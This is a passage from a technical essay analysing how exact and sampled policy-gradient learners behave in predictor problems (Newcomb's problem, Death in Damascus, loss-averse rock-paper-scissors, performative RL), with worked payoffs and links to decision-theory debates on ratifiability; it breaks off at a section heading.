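A sharp threshold requires the predictor to know p exactly. Bell and colleagues point out that the payoffs change continuously with the policy if the predictor has to estimate p by running copies of the agent. A small change in p then causes only a small change in the chance of each possible count.

Suppose the predictor runs an odd number of copies and fills the box if most of them one-box. With three copies, the box is full with probability 3p² − 2p³. The best policies are as follows:

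| Copies | Best p | J at best p | Starting points from which the exact gradient leads there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10.0 | p above 0 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 10.2 | p above 0.09 |
| 11 | 0.77 | 10.9 | p above 0.23 |
| 101 | 0.62 | 11.8 | p above 0.38 |

With more copies, the best policy moves towards p = 0.5 and its return towards 12.5, as with the sharp threshold. But the return now changes gradually with p, so a learner that approaches from above can stop at the peak if its steps are small enough. The sampled policy gradient remains −5 in every row because the copies' draws are separate from the agent's.

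Continuity also guarantees that a best policy exists. If a predictor required p to be strictly above 0.5, the return would approach 12.5 as p fell towards 0.5, but no policy would reach it. Bell and colleagues note that discontinuous problems may also lack a ratifiable policy.

### Predictors that punish randomness

In Nozick's original statement of the problem, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the player to randomize consciously, so the player can't gain by tossing a coin. In the numerical example, this makes J equal to 10 at p = 1 and 5(1 − p) everywhere else, so a policy that one-boxes 99% of the time earns 0.05 on average.

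Most learners can't find the best policy here. The formula that converts θ into p gives values close to 1 but never exactly 1, so every policy the learner can try is random and the box is always empty. The exact gradient, REINFORCE and ES all lead towards two-boxing, with a return approaching 5.

ES does better with the deterministic policy described earlier, which one-boxes only when its parameter is above 0. Each perturbed policy then earns either 10 or 5, and the average ES update favours one-boxing from any starting point, although the signal is very weak when the parameter is far below 0. REINFORCE can't use such a policy because it learns by comparing randomly drawn actions.

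A predictor that works from samples would penalise a small chance of two-boxing less. If it runs 100 copies and leaves the box empty when any of them two-boxes, the box is full with probability p¹⁰⁰. A policy with p = 0.99 earns about 3.7. The exact gradient favours one-boxing only when p is above about 0.95, so a learner that starts at p = 0.5 would still move towards two-boxing.

### When the best policy has to be random

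If the return of each action doesn't depend on the policy, the expected return of a random choice is a weighted average of the actions' returns, so it can't exceed the return of the best action. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) gives a general form of this argument. Randomizing can be strictly better only if a mixture of two options can be worth more than the average of their separate values, weighted by the same probabilities.

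A predictor that reads the action does not create this possibility. In a single decision, each action leads to its own prediction and has a fixed expected reward, so J is again a weighted average of those rewards. Restricting the learner to deterministic policies therefore does not lower the highest J it can reach. Kovařík and colleagues make the same point about Bob, who gains nothing from using a random robot if Alice can always see the result of the draw.

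If the predictor draws its prediction from the agent's policy, the policy enters J twice and randomizing can help. With two actions, the best policy is random exactly when the average of the two payoffs for a wrong prediction is higher than both payoffs for a correct one. In Newcomb's problem that average is (15 + 0)/2 = 7.5, less than the 10 for correctly predicted one-boxing, so a deterministic policy is best. In Death in Damascus, where the agent survives only if the prediction is wrong, the best policy is random.

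For other predictors, the best policy depends on how quickly the chance of a full box rises with p. Sjölander shows that always one-boxing is best if this slope is everywhere greater than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, and always two-boxing is best if it is everywhere smaller. Otherwise, he looks for the best policy where the slope equals the ratio, but such a point can either maximize or minimize the expected payoff. Suppose the predictor runs two copies and fills the box if at least one of them one-boxes. The slope then equals the ratio, 0.5, at p = 0.75, which is the best policy and earns 10.6. If both copies must one-box, the slope is 0.5 at p = 0.25, which is the worst policy and earns 4.4.

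Randomizing can also neither help nor hurt. Aryal and colleagues studied a version with prizes of 10 and 1 and a predictor whose forecasts are partly random. At an accuracy of exactly 0.55, the higher chance of winning the large prize is offset by the loss of the small one, so every p earns the same on average.

Icard gives two reasons to randomize that apply without a predictor. An agent may run out of time to think when the best option it has found is a random one, as a footballer taking a penalty might. Or the agent may have too little memory to carry out the best deterministic plan. He sets aside opponents who learn a player's probabilities, since the case for randomizing against them is obvious.

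His example of limited memory is a driver who will meet 35 stop signs, each with a 10% chance of a police patrol. A ticket costs 20, and the wear from stopping K times costs 1.1^K. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through 3, at an expected cost of about 27.1, but a driver who can't remember earlier signs can't follow it. For that driver, always stopping costs 28.1 and never stopping costs 70, but driving through each sign with probability 0.1 costs about 27.4. Here, too, a single probability enters the expected return more than once, because the driver applies it at every sign.

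## What do gradient methods do in Death in Damascus?

In Death in Damascus, the agent survives only when the predictor is wrong, so it does best by being hard to predict, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where it earns most when the predictor correctly expects one-boxing. Both the exact gradient and the sampled policy gradient lead to a policy that randomizes, and they lead to the same one if the payoffs are symmetric. Adding even a small charge for one action makes them lead to different policies.

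### The appointment in Aleppo

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) tells the story of a man who runs into Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says that he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised because their appointment was in Aleppo. Versions of the tale go back at least to the ninth century, according to *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019).

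Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem. Weeks in advance, Death predicts where the man will be and writes that city in his appointment book. The man dies only if he is in that city on the day. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, but whichever city he expects to choose is probably the one in the book, so he would do better to choose the other. Neither choice is ratifiable, and philosophers call this decision instability.

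Bell and colleagues model the problem with a Death who knows the action probabilities but not the draw. Let p be the probability of staying. Death goes to Damascus with probability p, survival is worth 10 and dying 0, so

q(stay) = 10(1 − p)

q(flee) = 10p

J = p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p).

Always staying and always fleeing both earn 0. The best policy is p = 1/2, which earns 5. It is also the only ratifiable policy, because the two actions are equally good only there.

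The action term is q(stay) − q(flee) = 10 − 20p. Raising p also lowers q(stay) and raises q(flee), each at a rate of 10, so the predictor term is −10p + 10(1 − p), which is again 10 − 20p. The exact gradient is the sum of the two terms, 20 − 40p. The action term alone and the exact gradient are both positive when p is below 1/2 and negative when it is above, so following either in small steps leads to 1/2 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1.

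A batch of 100 rounds at p = 0.9 shows why REINFORCE succeeds here. The agent stays in 90 rounds and survives 9 of them, for an average payoff of 1. It flees in the other 10 and survives 9, for an average payoff of 9. REINFORCE therefore makes fleeing more likely, which raises J. An action in Death in Damascus becomes worse as the agent takes it more often, and the averages for the two actions reflect this, whereas two-boxing in Newcomb's problem stays ahead by 5 however often the agent does it.

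Bell and colleagues also study an asymmetric version, in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. Fleeing to Aleppo is then worth 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p. The action term is 5 − 15p and the exact gradient is 10 − 30p, so following either leads to p = 1/3, where J is about 6.67. The payoff matrix, [[0, 10], [10, 5]], is still symmetric because escaping Death pays 10 in either city, so the exact gradient is again twice the action term.

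Bell and colleagues tested this version with learners that estimate action values and choose by a softmax formula whose randomness falls over time. These learners reliably reached the mixture of 1/3 and 2/3 if the randomness fell slowly enough. An ε-greedy learner, which takes the action with the highest estimate except for occasional exploration, can't settle on any policy in the original problem because it never chooses both cities equally often. Policy-gradient learners avoid this difficulty because their parameters set the action probabilities directly.

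### A charge for the journey

Now suppose that fleeing costs 1, whether or not the agent survives. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, uses these payoffs:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

The matrix is no longer symmetric, because escaping by staying pays 10 and escaping by fleeing pays 9. Fleeing is now worth 10p − 1, and the expected return is

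J = 20p(1 − p) − (1 − p).

The action term becomes 11 − 20p, which is zero at p = 0.55. The predictor term is still 10 − 20p, so the exact gradient is 21 − 40p, which is zero at p = 0.525.

| p | q(stay) | q(flee) | Action term | Predictor term | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | +1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0.525 | 4.75 | 4.25 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 4.5125 |
| 0.55 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | −1 | 4.5 |

The agent is least predictable at p = 0.5, where raising p slightly saves travel costs at almost no risk. Raising it further makes the agent easier for Death to predict. The exact gradient stops raising p when the added risk of a further increase would outweigh the saving. The sampled policy gradient raises p for as long as staying is the better action against the current prediction, so it stops twice as far from 0.5 as the exact gradient does. At that point the added risk cancels the whole saving, and the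 agent earns no more than it would at p = 0.5.

The policy with the highest return is therefore unratifiable, but it is stable under exact gradient ascent. J is a parabola that peaks at 0.525, so small steps lead back to that point from either side. Evolution strategies with small perturbations settle close to the same policy, although they need a great many trials to detect a difference in return of 0.0125.

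For a journey cost c of up to 10, the sampled gradient settles at p = 1/2 + c/20 and the exact gradient at p = 1/2 + c/40, so the difference between them grows with c.

| Cost of fleeing | p, sampled gradient | J | p, exact gradient | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 4.50 | 0.525 | 4.5125 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 3.20 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

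In the last row, the penalty for fleeing equals the value of survival, so an agent that flees gains nothing even if it escapes. The best policy still flees a quarter of the time, because this sometimes draws Death to Aleppo while the agent stays in Damascus.

Bell and colleagues give an example in which the ratifiable policy is far worse than the best one. If p is the probability of the first of two actions, the second action is worth −100(p − 1/2)² and the first is always worth 1 more. The expected return is

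J = p − 100(p − 1/2)²,

which peaks at p = 101/200 with a return of 0.5025. The action term is +1 everywhere, so the sampled gradient leads to p = 1, the only ratifiable policy, where the return is −24.

The optimum in this example is not even weakly ratifiable, because the agent mixes two actions with different values. The same is true of the optimum in the travel problem, p = 0.525. A REINFORCE learner that starts exactly at either optimum therefore moves away on average, whereas one that starts out always one-boxing in Newcomb's problem would stay there.

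### Must a rational choice be ratifiable?

Philosophers have argued over a similar question since the 1980s. As Khan explains it, Richard Jeffrey required choices to be ratifiable because an agent should judge its options by the beliefs it expects to hold once it has decided. The man in Damascus can't meet this requirement by simply picking a city, but Armendt cites a 1986 argument by Harper that he can meet it by choosing between the two with equal probability.

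Brian Skyrms described how an agent might arrive at such a mixture by thinking. In his model, the agent has a probability for each act it might choose, and deliberation changes these probabilities. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) gives perhaps the simplest version, in which the probability of an act changes at a rate proportional to its expected utility minus that of the alternative. For an agent that calculates causal expected utilities and believes Death's prediction matches its own p, this difference is 11 − 20p in the travel problem. This is the same as the action term, so deliberation stops at p = 0.55, where the sampled policy gradient also stops.

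*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) gives an example of this process in which a life is worth $1,000 and the journey costs $1. An agent that starts 90% sure it will stay values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. It therefore becomes more inclined to flee, which raises the chance that Death is in Aleppo, and it recalculates. The process ends at a 50.05% chance of staying, where both options are worth the same.

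The equilibrium is easy to confuse with the policy that maximizes expected return. For a Death who is 99% reliable, Khan reports that deliberative versions of causal decision theory (CDT) prescribe fleeing with probability 0.474, and explains this as the point where the two acts have equal expected utility. But at 0.474 staying is worth 4.75 and fleeing 4.25, and the two are equal at about 0.449. A fleeing probability of 0.474 maximizes expected return if Death forecasts a random draw from the policy and errs 1% of the time, so exact gradient ascent would settle there.

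Defenders of CDT disagree about whether an agent must reach equilibrium and what it should do there. According to Armendt, Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational agent must always be in equilibrium and should then perform the corresponding mixed act. James Joyce holds that an agent must use all the free information from deliberation, which leads it to the equilibrium, where it may pick any of the tied options. Armendt thinks CDT gives correct advice at every stage of deliberation, based on the agent's beliefs at that stage, and does not require the agent to reach equilibrium. For practical purposes, he recommends simply picking an option.

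Picking can do more harm when others can read the agent's policy. If the agent reaches the equilibrium and then always breaks the tie by staying, its policy is p = 1, so Death will be in Damascus every time and the expected return is 0 instead of 4.5. A learner's tie-breaking rule is part of its policy, so Arntzenius's mixed act is the closest match to what a sampled policy gradient learns.

Following the exact gradient is similar to holding the view that a choice need not be ratifiable. At p = 0.525, an agent that draws "flee" can calculate that staying would be worth 0.5 more. A defender of ratifiability concludes that the agent has no good reason to leave. But an agent that overrode every such draw would never flee, and its return would drop to 0. The agent gets the optimal policy's return of 4.5125 only if it acts on a "flee" draw that it would reject on reconsideration.

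The exact gradient leads to a mixture because it compares policies, and Death can't foresee which city a mixed policy will draw. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also gives different advice when it evaluates single acts. Khan notes that a simple evidential reasoner in the travel problem expects to die in either city, so it stays to avoid the travel cost.

### Egan's murder case

Andy Egan argued in 2007 that unstable problems are counterexamples to CDT. In his Murder Lesion case, Mary is thinking of shooting a rival. She is a good shot, but a brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10 and refraining 0. At first she doubts she will shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion, and CDT favours shooting. Egan thinks shooting is irrational, because anyone who decides to shoot should expect to miss.

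Armendt replies that Egan combines advice based on Mary's first beliefs with beliefs she acquires later. Under CDT, Mary should refrain once she expects to shoot. If she then expects to refrain, she should shoot, so Egan has no reason to stop her deliberation after one step.

The case becomes a predictor environment if we replace the lesion with a predictor that draws a forecast from Mary's policy and spoils her aim when the forecast is that she shoots. If she shoots with probability x, shooting is worth 10 − 20x and refraining is worth 0, so her expected payoff is J = 10x − 20x². The sampled gradient settles at x = 0.5, where she earns 0 on average, the same as if she never shot. The exact gradient settles at x = 0.25, where she earns 1.25 on average. Egan holds that she should always refrain, and neither gradient settles there, though the exact gradient comes closer.

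A change in policy would not affect a real lesion. Soares and Levinstein give Joyce's version of the case, in which 20% of people have the lesion and a miss has a payoff of −30. If the lesion occurred in 20% of training rounds regardless of the agent's policy, shooting would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average, and both gradients would lead the agent to shoot every time.

### When Death sees the draw

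The mixture protects the agent only if Death can't foresee the random draw. If he can, the agent dies in every round, and without a travel penalty J is 0 for every p. Both gradients are then zero and give the learner no signal. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, a predictor that foresees the draw lowers the expected return here, because the agent survives only if its action differs from the prediction.

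Armendt mentions a variant by Paul Weirich with the same result. In it, Death foresees any attempt to randomize, ignores his book, and tracks the man down. The man therefore dies whether he randomizes or not.

If Death sees the draw and travel costs 1, staying is worth 0 and fleeing is worth −1. Both gradients lead to always staying, which avoids the travel cost but not death. EDT also recommends staying, as does functional decision theory, which Soares and Levinstein defend. Under that theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs, including in Death's prediction. A causal deliberator at the equilibrium flees almost half the time, which adds the travel cost without preventing its death.

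Always staying is ratifiable by the learner's action values, because these include Death's response to each draw, but not by causal reasoning, since a man who is sure that Death is in Damascus should leave. Wolfgang Schwarz, who defends CDT, points out in the blog post *Dicing with death* that in such a case no choice or state of indecision is stable. He also wonders on his blog whether such problems are a reason to relax the ratifiability requirement even where some option meets it.

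### Paying for a coin

Arif Ahmed's objection to CDT adds a third option, which is to pay a small fee d and let a coin that Death can't predict choose the city. Lu reconstructs the argument in *On Dicing with Death*. Let x be the agent's probability that Death is in Aleppo, and suppose fleeing is free. By causal reasoning, staying is worth 10x, fleeing 10(1 − x) and the coin 5 − d. The first two values add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more, and the coin is never the best option. Yet half of the agents who buy the coin survive, and those who refuse it die.

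Schwarz replies that the result depends on what Death can foresee. An undecided agent needs a way to break the tie, and Ahmed assumes that Death can predict the tie-break but not the coin. The table shows the average payoffs in the four cases, on the initial assumption that CDT recommends indecision. The last column gives the result for a learner that chooses among staying, fleeing and buying the coin, and uses its own random draw as the tie-break.

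| What Death can foresee | CDT | EDT | Either gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 − d | 5 |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − d | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner does as well as the better of the two theories in every row of the table. When its draw is hidden from Death, it randomises between the two cities without paying for the coin. When Death can see the draw but not the coin, staying and fleeing return 0 in every round, so even the sampled policy gradient shifts the policy towards the coin. The sampled gradient therefore matches causal deliberation only while the draw is hidden.

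Lu defends CDT differently, arguing that the story is incomplete unless it explains how Death could foresee everything except a coin. Given an explanation, Lu finds it less obvious that the agent should pay. If the agent is a computer program, the explanation is easy to give, because Death can have the program and its seed while the coin is a physical source of randomness that the seed does not determine.

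In Soares and Levinstein's Death on Olympus case, CDT rejects the best option even without a coin. Surviving in either city is worth 1,000. A third option, climbing Mount Olympus, is worth 500 if Death is there and −1 if he is elsewhere. CDT rules out climbing because, wherever Death is, it is worse than going to either city. But if Death foresees the action, the cities return 0 and the mountain returns 500, so both gradients lead to the climb. If Death knows only the probabilities, the sampled gradient leads instead to an even mixture of the cities, which also returns 500 on average.

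## When does gradient ascent cycle, stall or stop at an inferior policy?

In Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, small steps along either gradient lead to a single policy from almost any starting point. In other predictor environments, a learner can stop at the lower of two peaks, cycle, barely move for thousands of updates, or repeatedly overshoot the policy it is approaching. Following the exact gradient in small enough steps prevents cycling and overshooting, but the learner can still stall or stop at the lower peak.

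### The lower of two peaks

The coordination game described earlier pays 2 if the agent and its copy both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If p is the probability of a, then

J = 2p² + (1 − p)².

| p | q(a) | q(b) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Bell and colleagues list three ratifiable policies for this game: always a, always b, and the mixture p = 1/3. The mixture has the lowest return of any policy, but it is ratifiable because both actions are equally good under it.

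Both gradients lead to always choosing a if p starts above 1/3 and to always choosing b if it starts below 1/3; neither leads to the mixture. A learner that starts at p = 0.3 therefore ends up with half the return it could have had. Using the exact gradient doesn't prevent this, because in this symmetric game it is twice the action term, so both point in the same direction. Once the learner always chooses b, it would have to raise p above 2/3 to get a higher return.

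Evolution strategies (ES) do slightly better if their perturbations are large. With σ = 1, they lead to a from any start above about 0.24, because some of the perturbed policies land beyond the dip. An entropy bonus can remove the trap. With a bonus of strength 0.65, the sum of J and the bonus has a single peak, at p = 0.998, and the exact gradient leads there from any start. Chen and Huang's guarantee for their method relies on the same effect. A strong enough bonus makes every stationary point of the exact gradient optimal for the objective that includes the bonus.

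### Circling in rock, paper, scissors

Bell and colleagues also describe a loss-averse version of rock, paper, scissors. The opponent draws its move from the agent's own policy, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. If x, y and z are the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, rock is worth z − 10y, paper x − 10z and scissors y − 10x. The expected return is

J = −9(xy + yz + zx).

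The uniform policy is the only ratifiable one, and its return of −3 is the lowest possible. Always playing the same action returns 0, because the opponent copies it and every round is a draw.

The table shows the average updates to the softmax parameters for an agent that plays rock slightly too often.

| Action | Probability | Action value | Sampled gradient | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
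| Rock | 0.4 | −2.7 | +0.108 | +0.216 |
| Paper | 0.3 | −2.6 | +0.111 | −0.108 |
| Scissors | 0.3 | −3.7 | −0.219 | −0.108 |

J depends only on how often the two players' moves differ, and they differ less when one action dominates. The exact gradient therefore favours rock and leads to always playing it. The sampled gradient favours paper most because paper beats rock, the opponent's most common move. As paper becomes common, scissors becomes the best reply, and then rock again.

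The sampled gradient is half the exact gradient plus a part that comes from the difference between winning and losing. The first part pushes the policy away from uniform, and the second moves it in a circle around uniform. Near the uniform policy, each full turn multiplies the learner's distance from uniform by about 19. The learner can't settle on a fixed action either, because an agent that nearly always plays rock still earns more when it plays paper.

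The same pattern occurs in replicator dynamics, a biological model of selection in which a type's share of the population grows in proportion to its advantage over the average. *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments* (2025) derives the condition for it, showing that the even mixture is unstable whenever a loss lowers the payoff more than a win raises it. According to *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008), the population then approaches a cycle along the edges of the triangle of possible mixtures, with one type at a time making up almost all of the population. *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (2015) shows that random mutation, which resembles forced exploration, can turn the growing spiral into a loop of fixed size.

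Gradient ascent can't cycle if it follows the exact gradient in small steps, because every step raises J and a cycle would have to return to its starting value. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) explains that learners can cycle when their update rule is not the gradient of any single function. Even then, a learner taking small steps can't cycle if it has only one number to adjust, as in problems with one decision and two actions, such as Newcomb's.

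Bell and colleagues' simulations used learners that estimate action values, not policy-gradient learners. Five runs with a softmax learner whose randomness fell slowly supported their conjecture that the policy never settles. In another five runs, an ε-greedy learner that explored 1% of the time switched between actions at longer and longer intervals. It averaged rewards over its whole history, so it needed more and more new rounds to change its estimates.

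In 1964, Lloyd Shapley proved that players who always choose the best response to their opponent's past play can cycle forever in a game with three actions, as *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) recounts. In versions of rock, paper, scissors where losses outweigh wins, such players end up in a fixed triangular loop, according to *Game Dynamics and Nash Equilibria* (2012).

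Bell and colleagues only conjecture that learning fails to converge in loss-averse rock, paper, scissors, but they prove it for the Repellor Problem, which they designed for this purpose. Its three actions form a cycle. Each action's reward is the probability of the next action plus a bonus proportional to its own probability. The bonus shrinks as the policy becomes uneven and reaches zero when any action's probability falls to 1/4. The uniform policy is the only ratifiable one, but a broad class of value-based learners, including softmax learners whose randomness decreases over time, almost surely never converges.

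The sampled policy gradient also fails in the Repellor Problem. Near the uniform policy, the bonus is about 5.1 times an action's own probability, so an action that becomes slightly more likely also becomes more rewarding, and the learner moves away from uniform. This lowers its return, because the uniform policy returns about 2.03, while policies without the bonus return at most 1/3. The exact gradient accounts for the bonus lost by moving away, and it leads to the uniform policy from any starting policy that uses all three actions.

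### Plateaus

With a softmax policy, both gradients contain the factor p(1 − p), so they almost vanish when the agent is nearly certain to take one action. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that almost always two-boxes therefore changes its policy very slowly, even under the exact gradient. The table assumes a learning rate of 1.

| Starting p | Exact gradient | Updates to reach p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
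| 0.1 | 0.45 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | about 24 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | about 205 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000005 | about 200,000 |

The delay comes from the softmax formula. A learner that adjusted p directly would see a slope of +5 everywhere.

A third action can make stalling worse, even without a predictor. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three actions that have fixed rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Each action's parameter changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. The second-best action's parameter therefore grows more than four times as fast as the best one's at first, and the learner gets stuck near a policy that always chooses the second-best action. It takes over 7,000 updates to escape.

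Their remedy gives less weight to rare actions that do worse than average. They describe the escape time as logarithmic in how unlikely the best action is at the start, but their bound also divides by the total probability of the non-dominant actions. With only two actions, that probability is p, so the plateau in Newcomb's problem would remain. The method also uses ordinary advantages, so it would still favour two-boxing if it learned from sampled rewards.

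An exploration floor shortens the wait. If the learner limits θ so that p stays between 0.01 and 0.99, it is never more than about 24 updates from p = 0.5. It then ends at p = 0.99 and earns 9.95 instead of 10 if it follows the exact gradient, but ends at p = 0.01 and earns 5.05 if it follows the sampled gradient. The limit has to apply to θ, because the gradient still vanishes if the learner mixes in a few random actions but lets θ fall without limit.

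Entropy regularization can speed up learning, but it doesn't change which action the learner ends up preferring with either the exact or the sampled gradient. The bonus pulls the policy towards an even mixture but never past it. At p = 0.001, a bonus of strength 1 raises the exact gradient from 0.005 to 0.012 and roughly halves the time to reach p = 0.5. With the sampled gradient, the same bonus makes the learner settle at p = 0.007 instead of 0. A fixed bonus also keeps the learner from reaching the best policy in ordinary problems. *Towards Principled, Practical Policy Gradient for Bandits and Tabular MDPs* (2024) notes this about one method in its experiments with ten actions.

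In loss-averse rock, paper, scissors, a bonus strength above 1.5 makes the uniform policy stable under the sampled gradient, so the cycling can end there, at the policy with the lowest return. If the penalty for a loss were only 5, the same calculation would give a threshold of 0.67. This agrees with *On Passivity, Reinforcement Learning and Higher-Order Learning in Multi-Agent Finite Games* (2018), in which two softmax learners still cycled in that game at a strength of 0.5.

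### Steps that are too large

When the best policy is a mixture, a learner can overshoot it. In Death in Damascus without a travel cost, the exact and sampled gradients both point towards p = 0.5, but the exact gradient is twice as large, so it becomes unstable at a learning rate of 0.8, compared with 1.6 for the sampled gradient. At a learning rate of 1, the average sampled update brings p to 0.5, where the return is 5. The exact gradient ends up alternating between p = 0.30 and p = 0.70, where the return is about 4.2.

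Multiplicative weights, a common learning rule in game theory, overshoots sooner because it changes θ by the full difference between the action values, without the factor p(1 − p). Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, study it in a model of drivers who choose between two roads. Drivers on the crowded road all have reason to switch, and if too many switch at once, the other road becomes crowded. The share x on the first road changes from one day to the next according to

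x → x / (x + (1 − x) e^(a(x − b))),

where b is the equilibrium share and a grows with the number of drivers and their learning rate.

Death in Damascus gives the same formula, with x = p, the probability of staying, b = 0.5 and a equal to 20 times the learning rate. Chotibut and colleagues' results imply that p converges to 0.5 if the learning rate is at most 0.4 and otherwise almost always ends up alternating between two values. At a learning rate of 1, these are 0.007 and 0.993. Death can then predict the agent almost perfectly on any given day, so the agent's return is only 0.14, even though it stays in Damascus half the time on average, which looks ideal. If fleeing reduces the return by 1, then b = 0.55, and large enough learning rates produce chaos, although the long-run average of p is still exactly 0.55.

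Sampling noise has a similar effect on a smaller scale. A REINFORCE learner that updates after every round with a learning rate of 0.01 keeps wandering around p = 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. This is more than twice the distance between the two gradients' resting points when the penalty for fleeing is 1 (0.525 and 0.55), so a single reading of p isn't enough to tell which gradient the learner is following.

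The noise fades if the learner approaches a fixed action, because the updates shrink as the policy becomes certain. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that, with fixed average rewards and no ties, the sampled softmax gradient converges to the best action with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. For two actions, the proof relies on a constant gap between their average rewards. In Newcomb's problem that gap is always 5 in favour of two-boxing, so the argument should carry over, and the learner should end up two-boxing even at a large learning rate.

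A learner that eventually reaches the best action can still take extremely long to do so. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a continuous-time approximation with two nearly equal actions and many much worse ones. As the learner chooses the bad actions less often, noise makes one of the two best actions dominate. If it is the wrong one, learning plateaus. Avoiding this requires a learning rate of roughly the square of the gap between the two best actions, or about 0.01 for a gap of 0.1. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves a matching guarantee for ordinary step-by-step learning, where smaller learning rates are more stable but slower.

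### Stability without a good return

Much of the theory of performative reinforcement learning guarantees convergence only to a performatively stable policy, which can be inferior even in very simple cases. In an example from Mandal and colleagues, an agent chooses action a with probability p and action b otherwise. The reward is 1/2 − εp for a and 1/2 + εp for b, where ε is small and positive. Always choosing b is stable and gives an expected reward of 1/2, but choosing a with probability 1/4 gives 1/2 + ε/8.

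Mandal asks how much stability is possible if the environment can respond in any way, even with sudden jumps. The learner uses a form of multiplicative weights, with a smaller step size for longer training runs. Training produces a mixture of policies. Before each episode, the learner picks one of its past policies at random, and the environment responds to that policy. This mixture can be stable even if the learner cycles forever.

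Mandal distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would earn more on average in the environments that the mixture produces. It is locally stable if no change of policy helps when the gain in each state is counted separately and weighted by how often the deployed policies reach that state. The two are equivalent when there is only a single decision. Mandal's method achieves local stability in any environment, with an error that shrinks as 1/√T over T rounds.

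Over several steps, local and global stability can differ. In Mandal's example, an agent must survive a series of stages. One of two actions is always safe and the other is sometimes fatal, and the environment makes safe whichever action serves the deployed policy worse. Suppose there are ten stages and the unsafe action kills 20% of the time. A mixture of nearly uniform policies, half facing an environment where the first action is safe and half facing one where the second is, survives about 35% of the time and is almost locally stable. It is not globally stable, because a policy that always took the first action would survive 55% of the time in those same environments. But if the learner deployed that policy, the environment would make the first action unsafe, and the policy would survive only 11% of the time. Neither kind of stability accounts for a new policy's own effect on the environment.

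Mandal also proves that global stability is achievable up to a fixed error if the transition probabilities always stay within a distance ε_P of some reference values. The error is at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this bound is 9, and no policy's return can exceed 10, so the guarantee is very weak over long horizons.

The guarantee is exact for a single decision, but it concerns stability rather than return. With the threshold predictor described earlier, the method converges to two-boxing, which earns 5, while the best policy earns 12.5.

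Another difficulty arises if the predictor also learns. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that when every player in a game descends the gradient of its own cost, the players can converge to points that are not equilibria, and that from almost every starting point they avoid some equilibria. For instance, suppose the first player chooses u to minimize u² + 3uv and the second chooses v to minimize −v²/2 − uv. Small gradient steps lead to u = v = 0, where both gradients vanish. But v = 0 is the second player's worst choice there, since any change in v would lower its cost if u stayed at 0. The point is still stable because the first player lowers u when v rises, and the second player's gradient steps then bring v back down.

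## Does selection favour dispositions that others can observe?

Evolution strategies learn to one-box because the predictor responds to each altered policy separately. Natural selection and imitation also compare whole agents, so they can favour one-boxing if predictors can tell one kind of agent from another. Economists have studied this condition since the 1990s, mostly in games of trust and cooperation. Their models include agents that look like one-boxers but take both boxes.

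### How preferences evolve

Most economic models take people's preferences as given and work out what people will do. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari modelled the preferences themselves as evolving. In what economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach, an agent's preferences guide its behaviour, its behaviour earns a material payoff such as money or offspring, and preferences that earn more become more common. What an agent wants can differ from what maximises its payoff. Someone who enjoys revenge, for example, may take it even when doing so greatly reduces their payoff. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) traces the idea back to Gary Becker and other authors of the 1970s.

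In Güth and Yaari's example, two players know each other's preferences, and a taste for reciprocity is evolutionarily stable. This means a small group of newcomers with other preferences can't do better than the existing population.

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) explains how such a taste can survive. A preference affects the agent's payoff directly, through the agent's own behaviour, and indirectly, through how opponents react to the preference. These effects correspond to the action term and the predictor term of the exact gradient. An unselfish preference has a negative direct effect, so it can spread only if its indirect effect is positive and outweighs the direct one. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has a direct effect of −5 and an indirect effect of +10.

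### Albert and Heiner's model

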